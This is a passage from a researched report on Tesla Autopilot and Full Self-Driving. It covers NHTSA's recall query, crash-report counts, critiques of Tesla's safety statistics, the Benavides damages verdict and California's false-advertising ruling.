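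The single-pull option directly addressed the accidental-override crashes. With it on, the car slows noticeably when the driver overrides the steering, which signals that the driver needs to take control. But owners had to find the setting in a menu, and the people who did not know how their cars behaved were both the most at risk and probably among the least likely to turn it on.

Closer monitoring at the start of a trip might have helped in a crash like the one at Delray Beach, where the driver had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds before the crash. The larger text could help a driver who was looking at the screen, but not one looking at a phone.

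In 2017 the NTSB had asked Tesla to make Autosteer unavailable on roads with cross traffic, a restriction that might have prevented the Warrenton crash. Tesla instead left Autosteer available on those roads and asked drivers to pay more attention there.

Because owners did not have to visit a workshop, the recall reached most cars quickly. Tesla had updated about 90 percent of the recalled cars by its first quarterly report, for early 2024. By the end of 2025 it had updated 2,007,492, or almost 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). These figures count the cars that received the new software and do not measure how well it works.

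### Did the recall work?

NHTSA had doubts about that within months. On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the investigation, it opened a recall query to check the remedy. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which opened the query, reports 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal crashes, six happened on slippery roads and five followed an accidental override, so all three earlier patterns had continued. The agency had no record of injuries in any of the 20.

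Twenty crashes do not prove that the recall failed, because no software update could prevent every crash. They occurred over about four and a half months, a rate of four to five a month. In the last year of the earlier review, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or roughly 17 a month. The rate appears to have fallen sharply, but the new count was preliminary, many cars did not have the update for the whole period, and crash reports can arrive late. A fair comparison would require the number of miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update.

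NHTSA's test results were more worrying. When its engineers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the old and new software began warning the driver. The letter describes only cars with the camera covered, though the Associated Press (2024) reported more broadly that the agency could not find any difference in the warnings. The result still matters because drivers can cover the camera and some older Teslas do not have one. The engineers also found that they could switch the single-pull option on or off while driving.

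NHTSA was also concerned that Tesla had left some updates out of the recall, and asked the company to explain why. Tesla had released these updates separately to reduce crashes on wet roads and collisions in high-speed turn lanes, two problems NHTSA had raised with it before the recall. An ordinary update may benefit drivers just as much, but in a recall the company has to acknowledge a safety defect, notify owners and report how many cars it has fixed, and NHTSA can then check the remedy.

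NHTSA's letter of 6 May 2024 contained 17 numbered requests. The agency asked how far each model had travelled with and without Autopilot, month by month from January 2021 and week by week after the recall. It also asked for the number of warnings, strikes and suspensions over time, and the number of cars with the single-pull option turned on. With those figures it could work out crash rates before and after the update, which cannot be calculated from the public crash reports.

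NHTSA also asked in the letter whether Tesla had estimated how many crashes each change would prevent, and whether it had tested the changes on people. The agency requested a list of every job at the company that involved studying human behaviour, and asked whether each position still existed. The Associated Press pointed out that Tesla was then laying off about 10 percent of its workforce.

Tesla had to answer by 1 July or face penalties of up to $27,168 a day, to a maximum of about $136 million. On 14 August, Tesla asked for more time on some of the questions, and NHTSA agreed a week later, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024). In 2025, CBT News' *Tesla faces new U.S. safety probe over FSD software* still listed Autopilot among the Tesla systems under investigation.

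As of December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced whether the recall remedy is adequate. Its query has therefore gone on for 31 months, almost as long as the investigation that led to the recall. Tesla stopped fitting Autosteer as standard to new cars in January 2026, but nearly all of the two million recalled cars are running some version of the remedy.

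## How many crashes and injuries, and whether the systems are safer than people

In May 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage it needed to calculate Autopilot's crash rate. The public has only the Standing General Order crash reports, which omit mileage, and the crash rates Tesla publishes without the underlying data.

### What the crash reports add up to

According to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), the first count under the order, twelve companies had reported 392 crashes of cars with Level 2 systems by 15 May 2022. At least 367 had happened since July 2021. Tesla reported 273, or 70 percent. Honda came second with 90, and no other company had more than ten, according to Teslarati. The companies gave the severity of injuries for only 98 of the crashes. Six of those were fatal and five caused serious injuries.

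By July 2026 Tesla's total had grown to 3,763, about 85 percent of all Level 2 crashes on file. That figure comes from Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026), which merged NHTSA's files and removed duplicates. The count for the first half of each year has more than quadrupled since 2022:

| January to June | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
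| Tesla crashes reported | 180 | 261 | 269 | 476 | 826 |

*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported 236 crashes in July 2026, a monthly record. Counts for recent months tend to rise further as late reports arrive; the count for May 2026 grew by 139 in a single update.

Much of this growth, perhaps all of it, could come from people using the software more. Tesla owners drove 4.25 billion miles on FSD in 2025, or 11.6 million a day, according to Briefly's *Tesla owners surpass 8 billion miles driven on FSD Supervised* (2026). They drove another billion in the first 50 days of 2026, or 20 million a day. Daily mileage rose 72 percent, and reported crashes rose about 73 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The periods do not match exactly, and the crash count includes Autopilot, so the comparison cannot show whether crashes per mile rose or fell.

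By mid-June 2026 the file contained 57 reported deaths in Tesla crashes, according to *Tesla ADAS Crash Reports Hit Record Highs*, a blog post by the vendor BASENOR that took the figure from Lambert. The real number is higher, because each report records only the person with the worst injury. The four fatal crashes in July 2026 killed at least seven people, according to 凤凰网's *4起致命事故、至少7人丧生！特斯拉辅助驾驶单月236起事故创纪录* (2026), a Chinese summary of Lambert's article. Three of them died in one crash in Maryland, but Tesla's report shows only one death. But the count can also include deaths unrelated to the software, because of the order's 30-second window.

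There is no comparable total for injuries because most of Tesla's reports list the severity as unknown. The best figures come from the 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022 that NHTSA studied in detail, in which 18 people died and 101 were injured. Those counts include casualties from crashes that the agency did not attribute to Autopilot.

Tesla also withholds the written account in 99.9 percent of its crash reports, along with the software version, so nobody outside the company can separate Autopilot crashes from FSD crashes. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their accounts. Electrek has been matching Tesla's reports to crashes in the local news using the remaining details, such as the town, time and speed. By October 2026, Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* listed nine fatal crashes that the police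 or press had described without mentioning driver assistance. Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more in November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

One of the nine happened in Lake Mary, Florida, where a truck ran into a Model 3 that had stopped in a live highway lane, killing a 43-year-old man. Troopers could not explain why the car was there. Tesla's report shows that driver assistance was engaged and the car was at 0 mph. The car may have stopped by mistake, or because Tesla designed it to stop when a driver does not respond to warnings. Tesla withheld the account that might settle this, as it did with others.

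Tesla's 85 percent share of the reports probably overstates its share of the crashes, because its cars automatically transmit data from many crashes, while most other makers rely on customers' claims. Ford had no way to learn of the fatal BlueCruise crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, according to NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. The NTSB concluded that nobody can be sure the Level 2 data are complete.

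### The 40 percent claim

The first official figure on Autopilot's safety was very favorable to Tesla. When NHTSA closed its investigation of the Williston crash in January 2017, it reported that crashes that set off air bags were almost 40 percent less frequent per mile after Teslas received Autosteer. Musk repeated the finding on Twitter the same day.

NHTSA counted 86 air bag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed (1.33 per million miles) and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards (0.81 per million miles).

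NHTSA did not publish the data behind its safety claim for Autosteer. Quality Control Systems Corp., a small Maryland company, sued for the data, received them in November 2018, and published its findings in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). For most of the cars, the data did not include the exact mileage at which Autosteer was installed. For 14,260 cars, NHTSA had counted 15 crashes before installation but no miles, which made the crash rate before installation look worse than it was. For another 8,881 cars, NHTSA left the miles driven between the last mileage reading before installation and the first one after it out of both periods. Those missing miles came to 2.6 times the distance it had counted as before installation for those cars.

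Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete mileage data. Among these, the crash rate rose by 59 percent after installation, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles.

That does not show that Autosteer caused crashes. The cars with complete records were only 13 percent of the total, and Quality Control Systems Corp. itself doubted that the data were reliable. Both calculations also covered all driving before and after Autosteer was installed, whether or not it was on. But the 40 percent drop came from the missing mileage, and by May 2018 NHTSA was calling its own analysis "cursory".

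### Tesla's safety reports

Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates in 2018. It counted a crash if an air bag or another active restraint deployed, which it said covered nearly any crash at 12 mph or more. It counted a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system had been on within five seconds of impact.

Tesla at first compared Autopilot with two kinds of manual driving, with and without active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. In January 2023 it merged the two and revised its old figures, saying it had found duplicate crashes and invalid mileage records. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compares the versions. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla had originally reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot and 48.8 for manual driving with active safety features. The revised figures were 21.6 on Autopilot and 101.6 for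 all manual driving. The manual figure had gone from about twice the Autopilot figure to nearly five times.

The new rate for manual driving almost matched the old rate for driving without active safety features. Noah Goodall, a transportation engineer, found this hard to explain, because Teslas switch on automatic emergency braking at the start of every drive and few drivers turn such systems off. He considered several innocent explanations and asked Tesla to clarify. He said of later figures that FSD seemed to perform fairly well on the surface, but that he had little faith in the numbers "because of Tesla's past deceptions", as quoted in The Verge Today's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*.

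In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer told investors that a car on FSD was ten times safer. That figure combined FSD with Autopilot, which people use mostly on highways. In November Tesla began reporting FSD alone, and the claimed advantage fell to about seven times, according to Reuters (2026). Tesla also began separating "major" collisions, in which air bags deploy, from "minor" ones, according to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*.

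In February 2026 Tesla added the number of collisions behind each rate:

| Driving | Major collisions | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla on FSD (Supervised) | 830 | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 16,131 | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 250 | 855,000 |
| US average, as Tesla calculates it | 4,989,713 | 660,000 |

Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the rates for manual driving and the US average, and Electrek gives the FSD rate. By these figures, a Tesla on FSD goes eight times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle, and 2.4 times as far as a manually driven Tesla with active safety features.

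Tesla makes its most detailed case for FSD's safety in *Article 39*, evidence it assembled to get FSD approved in Europe. It covers 1.9 billion miles that North American customers drove on FSD in 2025, separated by type of road. Compared with manually driven Teslas that had active safety features, cars on FSD had 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile on main roads, 50 percent fewer on busier city streets and 40 percent fewer on minor local roads. Automatic emergency braking also activated 74 to 84 percent less often, which suggests fewer close calls.

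Some of the European evidence is weaker. Tesla's test drivers covered 793,000 miles there without a collision that Tesla blamed on FSD. At a rate of one major collision every 2.2 million miles, a manually driven Tesla would have a 70 percent chance of covering that distance without one. Thai (2026) reported Tesla's claim of 5.2 times fewer collisions over 65 million kilometers driven by European customers. At the same manual rate, we would expect about 18 major collisions over that distance, so the claim is weak evidence about serious crashes.

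### Comparing like with like

Tesla's weakest claim is its eightfold advantage over the average American vehicle. Tesla counts its own crashes only when an air bag or similar device fires, but it bases the US average on crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. Many cars need a tow after a crash too mild to set off an air bag.

Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, used federal data on air bag crashes to recalculate the earlier ten-times claim for Reuters. He found that Teslas on FSD or Autopilot went about three times as far as the average vehicle between air bag crashes. Two other researchers checked his calculation. Benedetti said this did not mean FSD was three times safer, because the method had other flaws.

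A similar correction to the 2026 figures would put the average American vehicle at roughly two million miles between air bag crashes, close to the 2.2 million for a manually driven Tesla with active safety features. A Tesla using FSD would then travel about two and a half times as far between such crashes as either of them.

Comparing Tesla's rate with all police-reported crashes would make the mismatch worse. Only 18 percent of those crashes involve an air bag deployment, so an ordinary car would look five or six times safer than it is if only its crashes with air bag deployments were counted.

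The average Tesla is also newer, at 4.1 years old versus 12.8 for the average American vehicle, so many vehicles in the US average lack automatic braking and blind-spot warnings. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, likened the comparison to boasting that a jet is faster than a World War II bomber.

Tesla acknowledges that its US average has limitations, some of which make its own cars look worse by comparison. NHTSA estimates that drivers never report 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so the true crash rate may be higher than the official one. Underreporting probably matters less for crashes bad enough to need a tow truck. The comparison worth testing is with Tesla's own manually driven cars, which Tesla rightly calls the most direct because the same telemetry records both.

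### How the choice of road can look like safety

Suppose driver assistance makes no difference at all. Every car, with or without it, has one crash per 5 million miles on highways and one per 1.5 million miles in cities. Drivers do 90 percent of their assisted miles on highways but only 30 percent of their unassisted ones. These numbers are invented, but they show what happens over 100 million miles of each kind of driving:

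| | Highway crashes | City crashes | Total | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With assistance | 18 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 4.1 million |
| Without assistance | 6 | 46.7 | 52.7 | 1.9 million |

The assisted cars seem about twice as safe, although the assistance does nothing.

In Tesla's reports from mid-2018 to early 2021, cars on Autopilot crashed 43 percent less often per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. An MIT study had found that 93 percent of Autopilot miles, but only 30 percent of manual miles, were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more. A large federal study of ordinary drivers showed about twice as many crashes per mile off the freeway as on it. When Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, adjusted for road type, Autopilot's advantage shrank to 10 percent, and in two of the eleven quarters its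 crash rate was slightly higher than that of manual driving.

Goodall also adjusted for age, because Tesla owners were concentrated between 50 and 70 and few were young drivers, who crash most. The adjustment raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11 percent. It affects comparisons with the general public but not the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because he used the same age distribution for both.

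His result depends on which crashes he used to adjust for road type. He chose a broad category of severe and police-reportable crashes as the closest match to Tesla's definition. Using only air bag crashes would have preserved most of Autopilot's advantage, because in the same federal study they were about as common per mile on freeways as elsewhere. But the study covered only about 35 million miles and included roughly nine air bag crashes, too few for a reliable comparison. His 10 percent figure is therefore a reasonable but imprecise estimate.

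Road type explains less of FSD's advantage. According to Tesla, highways made up 63 percent of FSD miles in 2025 and 46 percent of manual miles. With the invented crash rates above, that difference would make FSD look only 1.2 times as safe as manual driving. Tesla's figures also show an advantage for FSD on each type of road.

### What happens when the driver takes over

Miles driven with FSD and miles driven manually may differ even on the same road. Tesla does not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or difficult maneuvers, and it acknowledges that these could affect when people choose to use FSD. If drivers switch it off in heavy rain or before an awkward junction, those riskier miles count as manual driving. The cars also differ, because Tesla limited the FSD group to cars with Hardware 4, its newer computer, but its definition of the manual group has no such limit.

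A driver may also take over as trouble develops and crash anyway. Tesla counts the crash as manual if FSD has been off for more than five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses a 30-second window. Critics often raise this, and in principle it could matter a great deal because FSD has so few collisions. If 5 percent of the 16,131 manual collisions should have been counted as FSD collisions, FSD's advantage would nearly disappear.

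The federal reports suggest that the true number is much smaller. Under the 30-second rule, Tesla reported 1,043 crashes in 2025 for Autopilot and FSD together. Even if all of them had involved FSD, that would be one crash every 4.1 million miles, and manually driven Teslas have major collisions nearly twice as often. The two counts use somewhat different definitions and both miss some crashes, but the five-second window probably does not explain most of FSD's advantage.

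A larger problem is that the figures measure the software and its supervising driver together, so even accurate ones would not show that FSD alone is safer than a person. Former Tesla employees who reviewed footage from customers' cars told Reuters they had seen drivers take over at the last second when FSD failed to recognize pedestrians in crosswalks. Counts of air bag deployments do not include those incidents.

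### What insurance claims show

Insurance researchers avoid some of these problems by comparing cars with and without a feature, instead of comparing miles driven. If the feature prevents crashes, cars that have it should have fewer claims in total, even counting those from when it was off.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organization of the IIHS, tried this with the Tesla Model S in 2018. Cars with Autopilot enabled had 13 percent fewer collision claims, which pay for damage to the insured car. Claims for injuries and for damage to other people's property did not change significantly. IIHS reported clearer benefits from the car's crash-avoidance features.

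HLDI found similar results for other makers, according to IIHS (2024). Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction, and neither did BMW's equivalent. These claims include many low-speed bumps in places where drivers wouldn't use these systems, which could hide a benefit on highways.

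In the 2024 IIHS study that the NTSB cited, Jessica Cicchino looked for that hidden benefit in police reports from 17 states, using the kinds of crash that these systems might prevent. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were in 62 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, compared with 54 percent fewer for those with only automatic braking and adaptive cruise control. But the benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system, so something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. The gap was widest after dark, and the cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights.

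None of these studies covers FSD, and the Nissans and BMWs had much simpler systems. But the headlight example shows how easily a difference between cars can be mistaken for a benefit of the software. Tesla's comparison of Hardware 4 cars with its wider fleet has the same weakness.

### The data that would decide it

Benedetti's recalculation is the closest thing to an independent study of FSD's crash rate, but he had to use Tesla's published totals. By contrast, Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the kinds of road they use and publishes the results in peer-reviewed journals.

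In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to make companies report their mileage, the number of cars on the road, crash severity, road type and driving conditions. In their letter, published by Markey's office (2026), they also asked for the data behind any public safety claim. NHTSA has described its reporting order as an early warning of defects, not a way to rank companies. With the data the senators requested, researchers could compare FSD and manual driving in the same model of car, on the same kind of road and in the same weather. They would still have to guess how much of any difference was due to which people choose to use FSD.

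A randomized trial would remove that guesswork. Tesla could give FSD to a random selection of owners for a year and count every major collision in their cars, whether FSD was on or off. It would also count major collisions in a similar group without FSD. The comparison would then not depend on when drivers took over or which roads they chose.

Such a trial would be large but feasible. Teslas in the United States average about 10,000 miles a year. If owners used FSD for a third of those miles and it halved their rate of major collisions while it was on, a group of 115,000 cars with FSD would have about 430 major collisions in a year, compared with about 520 in a group of the same size without it. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Tesla has more than three million cars on US roads and already gives owners free trials of FSD.

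## Lawsuits and the case over Tesla's advertising

When a Tesla kills someone while its driver is supposed to be supervising, prosecutors and juries decide case by case who is responsible, even if Tesla's overall crash rate is good. The first people they held responsible were drivers.

### A driver charged with manslaughter

On 29 December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad, who drove for a limousine service, was at the wheel of a Model S on Autopilot. The car left a freeway in Gardena, California, at 74 mph, ran a red light on a local street and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez.

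Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Aziz Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he seemed to be the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash in which the driver was using a partly automated system. The charging papers did not mention Autopilot, and did not need to, because Riad was still the driver under a Level 2 system and the legal question was how carelessly he had driven.

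A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*. The car had registered a hand on the wheel, and NHTSA later found the same in the crashes at emergency scenes.

Aziz Riad pleaded no contest and faced more than seven years in prison. In June 2023 a judge gave him two years' probation, including 90 days of house arrest. Fortune (2023) reported that December that he also had to pay $23,000 in restitution. The wife of one victim thought probation too lenient and blamed both Aziz Riad and Tesla, according to Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023). A civil jury can divide blame between a driver and a manufacturer, which the criminal court could not do because Tesla was not a defendant.

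### Tesla's jury wins in 2023

Tesla won two trials in 2023 over crashes that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. Justine Hsu's Model S swerved into a median on a Los Angeles-area street in 2019, and the air bag broke her jaw. She asked for more than $3 million. Tesla answered that it had told owners in the manual not to use Autopilot on city streets. In April, the jury awarded her nothing. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself.

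The second trial, in Riverside County, concerned Micah Lee, who died in 2019 when his Model 3 left a highway at about 65 mph and hit a tree. Two passengers survived with serious injuries. Their lawyers blamed a steering fault. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot was on. In October 2023 the jury found, by nine votes to three, that the car had no manufacturing defect. The case was mostly about whether the car had malfunctioned, whereas warnings to the driver had been central to Hsu's.

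In April 2024, just before a trial was due to begin, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang over the Mountain View crash. The NTSB had blamed both Autopilot's steering and the driver.

### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, three days after Autonomy Day, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S on Autopilot along a dark, rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The road ended at a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light, and the car drove through it at about 62 mph.

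McGee's Tesla hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far shoulder and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued McGee and Tesla. McGee settled, and the case against Tesla went to trial in federal court in Miami in July 2025.

McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which raised the car's speed above the 45 mph he had set and stopped the cruise control from braking. Tesla based its defence on this, arguing that McGee had overridden the system, that he had admitted fault from the start, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

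The plaintiffs replied that pressing the accelerator had not switched off Autosteer. The car was still steering itself on a road with cross traffic, where Tesla's manual advised against using Autosteer. Tesla could have made the feature unavailable there, as the NTSB had asked in 2017. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected it to help if he made a mistake.

Both accounts can be true. Tesla is right that a driver who holds down the accelerator while looking at the floor could cause the same crash in an ordinary car. But McGee might not have looked down for so long if he had been steering.

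### Musk's statements and the missing recording

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented the car, but she let the jury consider whether the design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. Musk's public statements were still relevant because, under Florida law, whether a design is defective depends partly on whether it is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and a company's publicity helps form those expectations. The plaintiffs therefore did not need to prove that McGee had watched Musk's presentation three days before the crash.

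Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, argued that even the name Autopilot showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. After the verdict, he said Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let people use it elsewhere, while Musk told the world it drove better than humans. Tesla later objected that Musk's remarks had unfairly influenced the jury, but Bloom rejected that argument, Electrek (2026) reported.

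The jury also heard about a missing recording. The Model S had saved video and other data from the seconds before the crash and sent a copy to Tesla. Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the data. Their expert then recovered the recording from the car's computer, and Tesla found its own copy. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing evidence. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

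The dispute mattered beyond this crash because Tesla controls much of the evidence about what its software did before an impact, and most families could not afford to hire an expert to recover that evidence from a damaged computer.

### The verdict

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. In Florida each party generally pays only its own share of compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses. Punitive damages punish the defendant, so Tesla alone owes those. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share for each plaintiff, which implies these totals:

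| Damages | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory, Benavides's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensatory, Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive | $200 million | $200 million |
| **Total** | **$329 million** | **$242.6 million** |

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, a quarter of what it now owed.

Tesla's argument that it had warned the driver is persuasive when the driver is suing, as Hsu was, but it was weaker against these plaintiffs. Benavides and Angulo were standing beside a parked car and had never agreed to supervise Autopilot. The jury could blame McGee for ignoring the warnings and still decide that Tesla should have protected other people from drivers like him.

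### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that carmakers should not have to insure the world against reckless drivers. In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July 2026 several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged the court not to make carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry, according to the Chamber's case summary (2026). That concern is fair if a jury is judging a 2019 car by 2025 technology. Such safeguards were unusual in 2019, but Cadillac was already selling a hands-free system that watched the driver's face and worked only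 on mapped highways.

Another brief, Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), argued that the punitive damages had no legal basis because the jury had held the driver primarily responsible. But a company can be responsible for a third of a crash and still have acted recklessly. The group's more serious argument was that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

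A Florida state appeals court had accepted a similar argument in February 2025, in a case about the 2019 Delray Beach crash. It ruled that the driver's widow could not seek punitive damages, partly because Tesla had warned drivers about Autopilot's limits and because the system met the industry standards of the time. The Eleventh Circuit has to apply Florida law, so that ruling helps Tesla, although the victim at Delray Beach was the driver.

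The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting. They argued that very large awards discourage useful innovation and that Bloom had failed to apply Florida's limit on punitive damages, usually three times the compensatory damages.

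The limit depends on which compensatory figure the court triples. Tripling the full $129 million gives $387 million, well above what the jury awarded. Tripling only Tesla's share gives about $128 million, which would cut the total Tesla owes to about $170 million. Tesla said the two sides had agreed before the trial to use its share, while the plaintiffs said the agreement was to use the full amount.

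The Eleventh Circuit does not appear to have ruled by December 2026.

### Settlements after Benavides

By late February 2026 Tesla had settled at least four more lawsuits over Autopilot crashes, for undisclosed amounts, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. Dozens of similar cases were still in the courts.

The settlements do not show that Tesla would have lost those cases, because one jury's $243 million award had made settling more attractive even if Tesla still expected to win most trials. For example, if Tesla had a 25 percent chance of losing $100 million at trial, its expected loss would be $25 million, and settling for less would save it money on average. Settling also keeps evidence about the software out of open court, where lawyers in the next case could use it.

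Tesla could still win cases in which the driver's own actions explain the crash. A 2026 crash in Texas killed a 76-year-old woman in her home and led to a lawsuit. The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Florida state senator Tom Leek proposed a bill that would have limited the liability of makers of advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in certain circumstances. The bill died in committee in March 2026, but legislators could introduce it again.

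### California's case against the names

These lawsuits were about particular crashes, but the California DMV argued that Tesla had misled buyers whether or not they crashed. It filed its charges in July 2022 and amended them in November 2023. California DMV's *Accusation* (2022) listed two names, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and two descriptions from Tesla's website. One described the system as designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the other, buyers would only need to get in and tell the car where to go, and it would find a parking space by itself after dropping them off.

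The DMV argued that these words presented the cars as autonomous when they were not. Tesla's website carried a disclaimer that the features available at the time required active supervision, but the agency responded that a disclaimer that contradicts the main claim is itself misleading and does not cure the violation.

Tesla answered that it had "clearly and consistently" told customers they had to supervise, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). Its lawyers also argued that "capability" described what the cars would do after future software updates, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reported. The wording partly supports that reading, but the reading makes the name a promise about the future. Yet in December 2020 Tesla had told the California DMV that it expected the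 final release of its city-streets feature to remain Level 2.

In its formal reply, Tesla (2023) made three further arguments:

- The US and California constitutions protect truthful speech that does not mislead, including a company's descriptions of its products.
- Tesla was entitled to a jury, rather than a hearing before an administrative judge.
- The DMV had known about the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving since 2016. It had investigated Tesla's advertising three times by the end of 2017 and taken no action, so Tesla had reasonably assumed that it approved.

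Tesla's free-speech argument is not enough on its own, because the Supreme Court has held since 1980 that the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The DMV and Tesla would still have to argue about whether the names misled people.

Tesla had better evidence for its complaint about the delay. In 2016 the DMV drafted a rule that would have treated terms such as "self-driving" and "auto-pilot" as advertising a car as autonomous if they were likely to make a reasonable person believe it was. The DMV removed those terms from the final version, and a company could reasonably have concluded that the names were allowed. But buyers knew nothing about the drafts, and the delay did not make the names any clearer to them.

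### The ruling and what Tesla changed

Administrative law judge Juliet Cox refused to dismiss the case in June 2024 and heard evidence for five days in July 2025. She concluded that the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving were misleading and broke state law. Electrek quoted her as writing that the name Autopilot followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers. She called the name Full Self-Driving "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

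A survey by Tesla's own polling expert found that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names, according to Electrek, which has been very critical of the company. Most buyers were therefore not confused, which supports Tesla's claim that its disclosures worked for many people. But if even a tenth of drivers overestimate a Level 2 system, many drivers may not be watching the road. NHTSA had raised the same concern about the name Autopilot.

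Cox proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the California DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence, so the ruling would not close Tesla's California factory. It gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name Autopilot or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days.

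Tesla dropped Autopilot the next month, and FSD already carried the label "(Supervised)". On 17 February 2026 the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla would keep both licences.

Around the same deadline, Tesla also stopped selling FSD for a single payment of $8,000 and offered it only by subscription, Electrek (2026) reported. The DMV had not asked for this change. Customers who paid the $8,000 were partly paying for what the car might do in the future, while subscribers pay for what it does this month and can cancel if it does not improve. It would therefore be harder for a subscriber to claim that Tesla sold them a promise it did not keep.

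Four days before the DMV's announcement, Tesla sued the agency to have the ruling cancelled. Konnath (2026), in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, reported that the company filed the case in Los Angeles County Superior Court and called the order "deeply flawed". Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused about whether they had to supervise the car.

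Tesla had already avoided the suspension, but it still had reason to fight the official finding of false advertising, which could help people who sue over crashes or ask for their money back. The court does not appear to have decided the case by December 2026.

### Why shareholders lost

Investors also sued Tesla over claims about its self-driving technology, including Musk's timetable. The proposed class action was filed in February 2023 and later led by two retirement and benefit funds from Oakland County, Michigan. It covered statements made from February 2019, the month of Musk's ARK interview, to February 2023. The investors argued that they lost money when it became known that Musk and Tesla had exaggerated the technology's safety and progress.

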